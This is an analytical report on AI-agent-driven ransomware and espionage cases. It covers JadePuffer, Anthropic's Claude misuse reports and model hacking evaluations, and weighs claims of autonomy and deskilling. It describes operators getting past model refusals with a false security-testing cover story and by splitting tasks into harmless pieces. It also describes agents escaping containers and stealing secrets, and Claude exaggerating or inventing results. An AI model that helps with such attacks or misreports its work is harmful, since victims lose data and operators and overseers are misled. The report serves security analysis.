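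In the extortion case, the human gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, including preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic still credited Claude with "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as which data to take. Three months later, when Anthropic announced a more automated attack, it wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in the earlier one. Both descriptions can be true, but the earlier case looked less autonomous when compared with the later one.

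No outside party publicly confirmed the details in Anthropic's report. The Japan Times (2025) attributed the number of victims and the word "unprecedented" to the company. Anthropic labelled the instructions and ransom notes in the report as simulated, so readers could not examine the originals.

### The espionage campaign and its critics

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described the more automated attack. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them.

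Human operators chose the targets and decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. Claude did the rest. Anthropic estimated Claude's share at 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work but did not show how it arrived at that figure. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic called the operation "what we believe is the first documented case" of a cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention.

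Several security specialists were unconvinced. Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as server addresses) that other defenders can search for in their own records. According to CyberScoop, he also argued that attackers could already do what Anthropic described. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* noted that without these indicators, organisations could not find out whether the same campaign had hit them.

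Dan Tentler of Phobos Group, speaking to Ars Technica, asked why Claude would do for attackers what it refused to do for everyone else. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked to automate cyberattacks* and heise online both repeated his remark.

Anthropic's report contains a reasonable answer to Tentler. The operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless separately. Raz and colleagues had split tasks in the same way with OpenAI's open models, which mostly complied. Beaumont's complaint about the missing evidence is harder to answer, because outsiders could not test the account without it. Anthropic did weaken its own story by reporting that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. The operators therefore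 had to check what it told them. A comment in the JadePuffer agent's code said that data was already backed up elsewhere. Clark found no evidence of this, and the comment may be an error of the same type.

Beaumont's complaint applies less to JadePuffer, since Clark published the attacker's server addresses and contact email. Anthropic was better placed to judge autonomy, though, because it runs Claude and could see what the operators asked for and when they gave approval. Sysdig saw only what reached the machine it was recording. From inside a victim's network, the espionage campaign might have looked as autonomous as JadePuffer did, because a few minutes of human review are easy to miss in several hours of activity.

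### Sysdig's cases from May 2026

On 29 May 2026, Sysdig recorded an intruder entering through marimo, an open-source tool for writing and running Python code. Clark reported that an agent tested several ways out of the application's sealed-off environment, took control of the host machine and copied the secrets stored for the whole cluster, including database passwords, cloud keys and an OpenAI key. The agent did not encrypt anything or demand money. Clark does not identify a victim or describe what any human did. There may not have been a victim, because Sysdig had planted text on the system.

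Sysdig had recorded a similar intrusion on 10 May. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, called it the first intrusion the company had captured that was driven by an AI agent. The attacker took cloud credentials from a marimo server and used them to reach an internal database, which the agent copied. Clark attributed only the work after the break-in to the agent. The agent requested a table that did not belong to the application it seemed to expect, which was one sign that it was improvising.

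Clark's account of the timing is inconsistent. He writes that the whole attack took under an hour, and Morin later repeated this, adding that there was "no hesitation between steps". But Clark's timeline runs from 18:23:44 to 19:32:23, almost 69 minutes, with a 48-minute gap between the end of the session on the marimo server and the first use of the stolen cloud credentials. Elsewhere Clark writes that the credentials were first used four minutes after they were stolen, which does not match his timestamps. If the timestamps are right, the attack included the kind of pause that Morin treats as a sign of a human making decisions.

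Clark summed up the 10 May case by saying, "We are watching attackers replace their scripts with AI." That description is more precise than "end-to-end" because it includes the attackers' role.

His claims also became broader over the following weeks. In May and June he wrote of the first cases that Sysdig had captured or observed, claims the company could check against its own records. The July wording, "first documented case", covers all published cases, so supporting it required a comparison with other companies' reports.

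### What "first" can mean

The table compares JadePuffer with the earlier cases. The last column shows whether anyone other than the company that announced the case has publicly confirmed it.

| Case | Reported by | Real victims | What the AI did | What humans did | Data encrypted? | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLock | ESET, August 2025 | None | Wrote the attack code and ransom notes in tests | Built and launched the program | Only in tests | Yes, from its makers at NYU, as a prototype |
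| Claude Code extortion | Anthropic, August 2025 | At least 17 organisations | Helped break in, stole and sorted data, wrote ransom notes | Directed the operation and set its methods | No | None |
| Espionage campaign | Anthropic, November 2025 | A handful, from about 30 targets | 80–90% of the tactical work | Chose targets and approved major steps | No | None |
| Intrusion of 10 May 2026 | Clark, 26 May | Not stated | The work after the break-in | Not stated | No | None |
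| Intrusion of 29 May 2026 | Clark, 4 June | Not stated | Took over the host machine and copied secrets | Not stated | No | None |
| JadePuffer | Clark, 1 July 2026 | One, unnamed | The work from the Langflow machine to the ransom note | Chose the victim and provided the servers | Yes | None |

If "first" means the first malware that itself uses an LLM while running, JadePuffer does not qualify. PromptLock, the first known ransomware of this kind, came ten months earlier. Raz and colleagues cite a still older demonstration, BlackMamba, in which an LLM wrote a program for recording keystrokes while the malware was running. The first JadePuffer attack did not use this kind of malware, since the agent sent its programs in from outside.

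JadePuffer was not the first extortion helped by AI either. The earlier Claude Code campaign had more victims, and Claude played a larger known role in the business side of the crime because it worked out what each victim might pay.

The evidence supports a narrower claim, that JadePuffer was the first publicly documented attack in which an agent took over a victim's database, encrypted records and left a ransom note. It is the only case in the table in which an agent encrypted a real victim's data, and Clark gives good evidence that an LLM agent did the technical work. Saying the agent performed every technical stage goes slightly too far, because it is unclear who broke into the Langflow machine or obtained the database login.

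That claim depends heavily on the encryption, which was one of the easier steps because the agent used a function built into the database. Anthropic reported that Claude had helped break into major technology companies and government agencies in the espionage campaign, which was probably harder than attacking a neglected server with an administrator's login. JadePuffer was new mainly because of the crime the agent committed, and much less because of its technical ability.

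JadePuffer could also be the first documented case without being the first to occur. Many victims never publicise an attack, and each company sees only part of what happens. Anthropic, for example, sees the misuse of Claude but not of models that criminals run on their own computers. Publication can also take months. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations going back to December 2025, including a data theft by an extortion group in which agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic does not date that theft, so it may have happened before JadePuffer.

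### Whether the precedents justified caution

Two of the outlets that covered both PromptLock and JadePuffer were more careful the second time. Infosecurity Magazine changed its headline verb from "discover" to "claim". ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025) had announced the "First-Ever" ransomware to use AI for encryption, but in July 2026 the Thai agency wrote only that JadePuffer was "potentially" the first of its kind.

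Security Affairs used wording that allowed both PromptLock and JadePuffer to be first. *ESET warns of PromptLock, the first AI-driven ransomware* (Paganini, 2025) had already given PromptLock the simpler title, and Paganini's JadePuffer headline added "End-to-End" and "Operation". At Expert Insights, Witts had attributed the claim that PromptLock was first to the researchers, but Asokan presented the claim about JadePuffer as fact. None of these writers explained their choice of words, so the changes do not prove that anyone had learned from PromptLock.

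The caution was still justified. PromptLock had shown that a security company could announce a "first" without knowing who had made the program or why, and reporters lose nothing by using the word "claim". But there was much less reason in July 2026 to suspect that JadePuffer was a research project, because Sysdig had recorded an attack in progress, whereas ESET had found a file that nobody was known to have used.

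The November 2025 dispute was the more useful precedent because it was about how much the humans had done, which many reporters in July treated as settled. Reporters could have used Anthropic's list of human decisions to ask Sysdig, for example, who chose the target and whether anyone approved the move to destructive steps.

TechRadar's coverage shows how easily this lesson was forgotten. In its 2025 story on the doubts about Anthropic's report, TechRadar wrote that the AI had still needed "vital human input". Eight months later, it stated in a headline that an LLM had run the entire JadePuffer attack. Fortune had been careful about both points in its November 2025 headline for Smith (2025), which attributed both the "first documented case" and the phrase "without substantial human intervention" to Anthropic.

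## Whether agents lower the skill needed for ransomware

Clark's July report describes one attack and ends by predicting many more. He argues that if an AI agent can do the technical work, people without much hacking skill can run ransomware too. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already warned in January 2024, in *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*, that AI was lowering the barrier for novice criminals. Clark's report adds a recorded attack in which an agent did most of the work.

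### From "no deep expertise" to "no expertise"

Clark writes that an agent can join known techniques together, so its operator doesn't need "deep expertise in any one step". The main barrier to carrying out an attack therefore becomes the cost of running an agent, which is close to zero if the agent runs on stolen AI access. When an attempt costs almost nothing, attackers can try every old flaw on every machine they can reach, which puts neglected systems at greater risk.

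Infosecurity Magazine made the claim stronger, writing in its list of Sysdig's takeaways that the stages of the attack had become achievable "without any operator expertise". Unlike Clark's sentence, this wording rules out an operator who knows a little about every step, or who is good at something other than hacking, such as setting up agents.

Clark was partly responsible for this, because his conclusion also goes further than his earlier sentence. If the floor is "whatever it costs to run an agent", an attacker needs only money, not skill. He repeated the line to CyberScoop on 6 July and applied it to "a full ransomware operation", but in the same interview he said that a human had chosen the victim and provided the servers.

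Money can replace skill only if people can get a working agent and use it without knowing much. Some evidence suggests this is becoming easier. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), a news report of 24 November, the NCSC describes attackers using ready-made "agentic offensive frameworks". Developers originally built this software for red teaming, in which specialists attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences. Attackers combine it with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Users of such a framework don't have to build an agent, but they still have to install the framework, connect it to a model and point it at a target.

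### What the JadePuffer attack can support

Showing that agents lower the skill needed for ransomware would require a case in which an unskilled person succeeded. Sysdig knows almost nothing about JadePuffer's operator. An expert who wanted to save time could have left the same programs on the Langflow machine as a beginner who understood none of them. The attack shows that the operator didn't have to carry out the technical steps, but the operator may have been able to.

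Two of the operator's known tasks, choosing a victim and renting servers, take little technical skill. The agent also had the database administrator's login, which gave it access to the most important server. Stealing that login by breaking in somewhere else would have taken some skill, but buying it would have taken only money and a seller.

Even if a human supplied the login here, agents may not need that help for long. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In most of these cases, the models got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials.

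Clark told CyberScoop that he expected more attacks "given how cheap this agentic ransomware operation is to run". He is probably right that it was cheap, but Sysdig published no cost figure and could not identify the model or see the operator's side of the attack, so he did not know the actual cost.

The argument about stolen access has a similar gap, because Clark doesn't report that JadePuffer's agent ran on a stolen account. If it did, somebody had to steal the access first or pay a reseller for it. The "close to zero" cost also covers only the AI bill, not the servers, the login or the operator's time.

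Clark's point about old flaws fits the attack in one respect, because the flaws in Langflow and Nacos were both old. But criminals could already attack neglected systems on a large scale without an LLM, as they did in the earlier mass attacks on MySQL databases. This particular crime required little skill even before agents arrived, because a simple script can find an open database, delete its contents and leave a ransom note.

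Unlike a script, the agent could cope with unforeseen failures, such as the faulty Nacos account, where an unskilled operator would probably have given up. This is the best support the case offers for Clark's view, and it applies mainly to systems too irregular for a script.

The attack does not show whether agents will try old flaws everywhere, because Sysdig reported only one victim, whom a human had chosen. Clark told CyberScoop in July that the company had not yet seen operations against others. According to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, the NCSC rates it as likely that attackers will be using AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale.

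### Damage is easier than income

JadePuffer's agent did plenty of damage, but with the key apparently lost, the attacker had nothing to sell.

Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official who now runs the ransomware research centre at the security company Halcyon, had described a very similar failure earlier in the year. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that she spoke at the RSAC 2026 security conference about criminals who had used AI for the various parts of a ransomware attack and then joined the parts together badly. She said "they forgot to make the keyhole", meaning that they had left out any way to decrypt the files.

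Kaiser thinks AI will help amateurs much more than sophisticated criminals in the near future. She expects their attacks to be manageable individually, but so numerous that they overwhelm the people who sort through security alerts. The Register headlined an April interview with her *Criminal wannabes even more dangerous than the pros, says ex-FBI cyber chief*, and warned in the subheading that victims of attackers who don't know what they are doing might never get their data back.

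Halcyon sells protection against ransomware, and Kaiser's anecdote about the missing keyhole concerns an unnamed case. But she told it before Sysdig published anything about JadePuffer, and the two failures are strikingly similar. A clumsy attacker can be worse for the victim than a professional, who usually has a working key to sell. Such failures also hurt the attacker's business, because victims who expect to get nothing back have little reason to pay.

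A missing key is easy to fix, however, so it won't protect anyone's income or data for long. Dealing with victims may be a more lasting obstacle. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points to two groups, DragonForce and FulcrumSec, that have a record of stealing data, negotiating with victims and sometimes getting paid. DragonForce has told victims that it has lawyers on its staff. The security company GuidePoint regards this claim as a way to pressure victims by implying that the group understands their legal exposure.

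Lawfare argues that earlier reports of AI-assisted extortion described incidents "disconnected from mechanisms to make money". One of its examples is a single hacker who used several LLMs to breach nine Mexican government agencies within weeks, which gave the hacker a great deal of access but did not by itself bring in money.

AI may also help with the business side, as Claude did in the 2025 extortion case by working out what to demand. But neither that case nor JadePuffer shows an LLM persuading a victim to pay.

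Newcomers could also enter the business before agents existed, through ransomware-as-a-service. Developers rent their ransomware to other criminals, known as affiliates, who carry out the attacks. Halcyon (2026) acknowledges in a paper for security executives that this model had already lowered the barrier to entry. It predicts that services with built-in AI will let inexperienced people run complex attacks and reduce the need for experienced affiliates.

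The reasoning for the prediction is sound, although the company making it has something to sell. An affiliate can rent working encryption, which JadePuffer's operator lacked. Affiliates have traditionally had to know how to break into a network, but an agent could supply that knowledge. A beginner with rented encryption and an agent would be a more serious threat than JadePuffer was.

It is hard to tell how far this has happened. Kaiser said in June that the number of AI crime tools on underground markets had exploded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. Computer Weekly's *The 'year of AI'* (2026) covered the same speech under a headline about an "influx" of ransomware attacks. A growing number of tools for sale is good evidence of demand but weaker evidence that the tools work, because criminals exaggerate in their advertisements.

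### Experts get faster too

Some of the evidence people cite that agents lower the skill needed for ransomware is about speed. In a warning about lost response time printed in Infosecurity Magazine, Renfrow compared the agent with "an experienced operator", not a beginner. An expert who works ten times as fast can attack many more victims even if no beginners take up ransomware.

The NCSC's account in November also fits this reading. It found that, compared with people who lack these tools, the frameworks work faster, search exhaustively, learn from their failures at once and cost little to run at scale. But it said that they "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", as Martin quotes it, and that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the NCSC's annual review, rates it highly likely that AI will increase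 attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, and unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals.

All of this would help a capable gang at least as much as a novice. For victims, faster experts would mean more attacks by groups that can negotiate and usually hand over a key, while an influx of beginners would mean more attacks like JadePuffer's, after which victims can recover their data only from backups.

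### What models can do in tests

The JadePuffer case can't establish the minimum skill an operator needs, but controlled tests can at least measure what a model can do without human help. The AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, runs such tests by building simulated company networks and having models attack them. One of these networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. It represents a small company with weak defences, and the institute deliberately left a route through it.

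In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete that network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also completed a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

On 1 December, the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports results from a much harder network. Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and did not deliberately leave a way in. It wanted to find out whether models could discover one themselves, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra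 both did so in every run they completed.

The Next Web's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the five-hour run was the model's fastest. It cost about $50 and took roughly a third of the model's median time.

| Network | Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | – | – |
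| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. The network had automated defences but no security team watching and responding. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, roughly like that of an attacker who already had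 a foothold.

Even with that head start, the models had no login credentials, whereas JadePuffer's agent already had the administrator's login when it reached the database server. The newer models therefore had to do part of the job that somebody or something else had done for JadePuffer, on a network that experts had tried to secure. According to Thesis9, they needed only a high-level goal. These results support Clark's claim about expertise much better than the attack he reported does, at least for someone who can get the same model without its safeguards.

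The result doesn't show what agents could do in June, though. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The model JadePuffer's operator used was probably much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, and it faced a far easier target.

These prices supply some of the figures missing from Clark's argument about cost. The lowest demand in Anthropic's 2025 extortion case was $75,000, and one payment of that size would cover more than 400 runs at $168 each. Real attackers would also pay for failures and for time spent on worthless targets. Even so, the AI bill is unlikely to deter anyone with a reasonable chance of getting paid, and access to the model is a harder problem for attackers than its price.

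OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. These figures don't measure how often a determined person could get a whole attack past the safeguards, and in JadePuffer's attack the agent sent more than 600 programs. But if most attempts fail, finding the ones that work takes some skill. Safeguards may therefore preserve part of the skill requirement, though attackers would need that skill to get a model to cooperate rather than to break into a network.

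That protection is much weaker for models that anyone can download. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed a simulated network attack, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The agencies that tested it found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot has since released the model for download. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it is far too large for an ordinary computer, so a beginner would have to rent powerful hardware or buy access from a company that runs it, neither of which takes much hacking skill.

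Models have also begun to find unknown flaws, whereas JadePuffer relied on old, well-documented ones. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the testing company Irregular had models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 percent. Neither solved any in the top category, "elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels may be a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. An operator who could use such a model freely would not need the expertise to find a new flaw or the patience to look for an old one.

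### Tests with novices

The institute's specialists set up the models and networks in these tests, and nobody measured whether an untrained person could have done the same. Biology researchers have studied that question more directly, because they worry that LLMs might help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an experiment with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. Researchers gave them all four hours of training in using LLMs, then randomly split them into two groups. The control group had the internet, and the other group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Everyone worked alone on the same five laboratory tasks over eight weeks, with email and messaging blocked to prevent outside help.

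A similar trial of hacking would test Clark's claim far better than another recorded attack. Researchers could ask beginners to break into a simulated network, giving one group an agent and the other only internet access, and compare how many in each group succeed. To distinguish doing damage from earning ransoms, they could also check whether participants can restore the data they encrypted. JadePuffer's operator would probably have broken in but been unable to restore the data.

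*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared four groups: experts, novices without AI, novices with LLMs, and LLMs working alone. The institute's tests of simulated networks correspond only to the last group. Without the other three, nobody can tell how close a beginner with an agent comes to an expert, or whether the beginner hinders the agent. Someone who doesn't know what ransomware needs may not ask the agent to save the encryption key, or may not notice that it is missing.

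The results of the biology trials wouldn't transfer directly to ransomware, because a person in a laboratory has to carry out the model's advice by hand, while a hacking agent carries out the steps itself. An operator's clumsiness therefore matters less in hacking, and LLMs could well help novice hackers more than novice biologists.

### What the statistics can and cannot show

If agents were already bringing many new people into ransomware, the number of attacks should rise. It has been high, but the figures for early 2026 don't show a clear surge. *Monthly Threat Pulse* (2026), from the security company NCC Group, counted 775 attacks in March, 22 percent more than in February. But the first-quarter total was 3 percent lower than the previous quarter's, so the one-month jump is poor evidence of a trend. Halcyon puts the increase in known attacks at 13 percent over a year.

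Neither figure separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't. An increase could come from new gangs, better reporting or more victims refusing to pay, since many such counts come from the websites where gangs list victims who haven't paid. One gang, Qilin, accounted for 18 percent of NCC Group's March total, so decisions by a few established groups can change the numbers considerably.

Counts based on gangs' websites would also miss an attack like JadePuffer's. Its operator left a note inside the victim's database, and Sysdig found no trace of the contact address on any victim forum. If beginners with agents mostly attack neglected servers and never publish victims' names, their attacks could multiply without changing the counts much. The counts also don't include who paid, so they can't be used to judge whether crime has become easier to profit from.

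Figures on software flaws are easier to misread. On 3 November, NCSC head Richard Horne said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. He said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

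These figures count repairs rather than attacks, and criminals may never use a flaw that somebody finds and fixes. Even a count of exploited flaws would not measure attacks, because it would include each flaw once whether criminals used it against one company or ten thousand. The figures also have little bearing on Clark's argument about old flaws, because an agent that tried every known flaw from the past ten years would add nothing to the number found in 2026.

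In September, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. In his 3 November speech, Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin reported that experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws.

Three weeks later, the agency reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The two statements can both be true, because criminals who already attacked companies may have switched to the new frameworks, which would increase AI-assisted attacks more than total attacks. The agency also describes the frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, so investigators are more likely to recognise an attack that uses one than an attack by someone who asked a chatbot for help.

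The NCSC's report is the best evidence so far that criminals are using agents widely, but it doesn't establish who those criminals are. To find out whether ransomware now takes less skill, investigators would have to study the attackers, for instance by recording how many of those arrested had hacked before. Recovery firms could also publish the share of victims who find that no working decryption key exists. If that share rose along with the number of attacks, it would be a good sign that more beginners were carrying them out.

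## What followed between July and November 2026

On 20 July 2026, Sysdig published a second report on JadePuffer. According to Clark, the attacker had returned to the same Langflow machine through the same flaw, this time with a finished ransomware program called ENCFORGE. During the first attack, the agent had written small programs and used the database's own encryption function. ENCFORGE encrypts files across a whole machine, targeting about 180 file types, including trained AI models, training data and the indexes that AI applications search.

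### What was new in the second attack

The most important change was that ENCFORGE locks its encryption key with a public key built into the program, and only someone with the matching private key can unlock it. An operator with that private key could restore paying victims' data, which nobody seems to have been able to do after the first attack. Clark found a reference to a companion tool for generating keys, but he doesn't report finding the tool or a decryption program.

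ENCFORGE cannot send files out of the victim's network. Many ransomware groups also steal data and threaten to publish it, but JadePuffer's operator could only threaten to withhold the key.

The agent's job was to get ENCFORGE running. It tried to download the program into Langflow's container, a sealed-off environment on a larger machine, but the download failed. It then wrote and revised scripts to get out of the container and start ENCFORGE on the host. Clark counted six scripts in 5 minutes and 24 seconds, although his timeline shows seven versions over 5 minutes and 27 seconds, with gaps of 22 seconds to almost two and a half minutes between them. He treats the quick change of plan as a sign of an agent, but he doesn't report a test with planted text this time, so the evidence for autonomy is weaker than in July's first report.

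Clark shows that the download failed and that the file was missing from the container, but he doesn't explain how the agent's final script could later copy it out. Sysdig took the copy it analysed from the attacker's server, and Clark didn't publish the result of the script's last step, which was to count the encrypted files. His report is good evidence that the agent tried to run ENCFORGE, but it doesn't establish that ENCFORGE encrypted anything.

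### The link between the attacks

Clark linked the two attacks mainly by their shared contact email address. An imitator could have copied the address from Sysdig's 1 July report, but victims' messages would then have gone to the first attacker instead. The shared email address, the reused internet address and the return to the same machine are together convincing evidence of a single operator, though they don't show that the same AI model carried out both attacks.

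The time between the attacks is less certain. Campus Technology, summarising NCC Group's July threat report, wrote that the agent returned after 17 days. ZeroFox put the interval at about three weeks and concluded that the operator could improve its tools on a "three-week development cycle". But a detection rule in Clark's report is dated 15 July, so Sysdig had ENCFORGE within two weeks of publishing its first report. ZeroFox's figure is close to the 19 days between Sysdig's two reports, which is weak evidence of how long anyone spent writing the program. ZeroFox acknowledges that the operator may have had it before the first attack.

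### Whether the operator still looked like an amateur

Walton, whose criticism Scholes published in July, had called the operator unskilled because of the unsaved key and the payment details. ENCFORGE fixes the first problem, at least in theory, and its ransom note avoids the second by leaving out payment details. ZeroFox saw these changes as deliberate learning that brought JadePuffer closer to professional ransomware groups.

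A better program is weak evidence of a better operator, because the operator could have bought it or had an AI write it. The operator's behaviour still looks careless. Clark writes that JadePuffer returned after Sysdig had published its first report, yet it reused an email address and an internet address from that report, on a machine that Sysdig was evidently recording. ZeroFox took the return as a sign that the operator had kept or regained access to the victim's systems despite the publicity. But the machine was probably a decoy, in which case Sysdig had left it open and the operator failed to recognise it both times.

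The ransom note tells victims to send their "unique ID", but the text Clark printed doesn't include one. The program may have put the ID somewhere else. If it didn't, victims would have had trouble following the instructions.

### "Built to destroy AI models"

Clark's title describes ENCFORGE as "ransomware built to destroy AI models". The word "destroy" fits the first attack better, because ENCFORGE's design allows recovery.

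ENCFORGE's focus on AI is real but hard to measure. Clark names 22 file types connected with AI or data science but doesn't publish the complete list of about 180. He also mentions Apple office documents, password stores, and Windows code that closes Outlook and Word. The best evidence of deliberate targeting is the program's help text, which uses two AI file formats as examples of types an attacker might add. Without the full list, readers can't judge his claim that ENCFORGE is not a general-purpose encryption program adapted for AI systems.

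Clark exaggerates how hard it is to recover a model. He writes that encrypted model files "cannot be restored", but he also recommends keeping offline copies, and a company with a recent copy could restore its model from that. He argues more carefully that an old copy might lack weeks or months of training. He estimates that rebuilding a model costs $75,000 to $500,000 but doesn't show how he calculated this. He also warns that a ransom could cost "millions of dollars", although the ransom note he printed includes no amount.

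### Whether the press was more careful

Infosecurity Magazine became less careful about the claim that JadePuffer was the first to run a ransomware campaign end to end with an LLM. Its 6 July headline used the verb "claim", but on 20 July *JadePuffer Returns with Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) said the operator was "documented as" the first. A subheading in the later article also refers to costs "where backups do not help", though the text below it makes Clark's narrower point about work done since the last backup.

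The Stack, a technology news site, reported that researchers had "spotted" JadePuffer wiping AI model files. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models* (2026) went further, describing "significant financial and operational harm" that Clark had not reported.

The Hacker News (2026) published the most careful account. It pointed out that Sysdig had described a single session and had not named an organisation or published the number of encrypted files, so the evidence showed only "a live encryption attempt". Its reporter asked Sysdig about the wider campaign and how confident it was in linking the attacks, and reported that the company had not replied by publication. But the article repeated Clark's count of scripts and did not raise the problem of the missing file. Neither The Hacker News nor Mascellino mentioned that a human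 had chosen the victim in the first attack.

CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, covered the first attack in *Cyber Brief 26-08* (2026), a monthly summary of published reports. CERT-EU attributes the finding to security researchers, says "the threat actor" broke in, and doesn't call the attack the first of its kind. But it also mentions "severe operational disruption", which Sysdig had no way of observing at the victim's company. CERT-EU worked from Sysdig's page, so its entry doesn't independently confirm the attack.

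### What advisers told organisations to do

By mid-July the case was appearing in professional advice, including Mishcon de Reya's client briefing of 14 July. *How Agentic Ransomware is Changing Enterprise Cybersecurity* (Underhill, 2026), published on the security site eSecurity Planet on 22 July, stated in its summary that agentic ransomware "is reshaping cyberattacks". At that point, Sysdig had reported two attacks by one operator. WatchGuard's tracker page, *Ransomware*, explains that the company added "Agentic" to its list of ransomware types because of JadePuffer.

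The table separates advice that would apply to any attack from advice about AI.

| Source | Ordinary security | Protecting AI systems | Dealing with an AI attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishcon de Reya, 14 July | Install updates, protect administrator accounts, divide up networks | Find AI platforms, monitor them and limit what they can reach | Plan for faster attacks and check whether unusual automated activity would be noticed |
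| Clark, 20 July | Update Langflow, restrict control of containers, replace exposed passwords | Keep offline copies of models and keep AI keys out of Langflow | None |
| The Hacker News, July | Install a newer Langflow version, restrict control of containers | Keep offline copies of models and replace exposed AI keys | None |
| NCC Group's full report, as told by Campus Technology | Install updates, restrict control of containers | Keep offline copies of models and keep AI keys out of Langflow | None |
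| NCC Group's press release, 26 August | Control access, fix flaws, monitor systems, respond quickly | None | Teach staff to recognise AI-generated content and use AI in defence |
| Microsoft podcast notes, 26 August | Basic security hygiene | Understand the organisation's AI infrastructure | None |

Most of this advice would have been the same if a person had carried out the attack, and some of the advisers acknowledged this. Mishcon de Reya wrote that the attack began with an exposed system that already had a fix available. The firm's *Monthly Cyber Threats Report* (2026) discussed the case alongside a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance expected advanced AI to speed up and amplify existing threats rather than create entirely new types of attack.

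The useful additions are about AI as a target of attacks. Keeping offline copies of models is ordinary backup advice, but a company may not have thought to apply it to files its developers produce. Clark's advice to keep AI keys out of Langflow is harder to follow, since applications built with Langflow need those keys to call paid models. He doesn't suggest another way to supply them.

Clark told readers to install Langflow 1.3.0 or later, which fixes the flaw that JadePuffer used. The Hacker News recommended 1.9.1 instead, because attackers had since begun exploiting two other flaws that 1.3.0 leaves open. Clark's company, Sysdig, had studied one of those flaws with decoy machines in March, so it knew that 1.3.0 wasn't safe.

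There was almost no specific advice on dealing with an AI attacker. Mishcon de Reya suggested asking whether security teams could detect "autonomous reconnaissance" but didn't explain how to recognise it. None of the lists of advice includes planted text, the one technique from the JadePuffer case that exploits a weakness peculiar to LLMs.

### Two versions from NCC Group

NCC Group made stronger claims about JadePuffer's autonomy in its press release than in its full report. In the release, NCC Group (2026) called JadePuffer "the first known fully autonomous end-to-end AI-driven agent" and wrote that it had attacked "without human instruction". In the full report, according to Campus Technology, NCC Group acknowledged the human's part and described JadePuffer as a tool that "actively supports ransomware operations".

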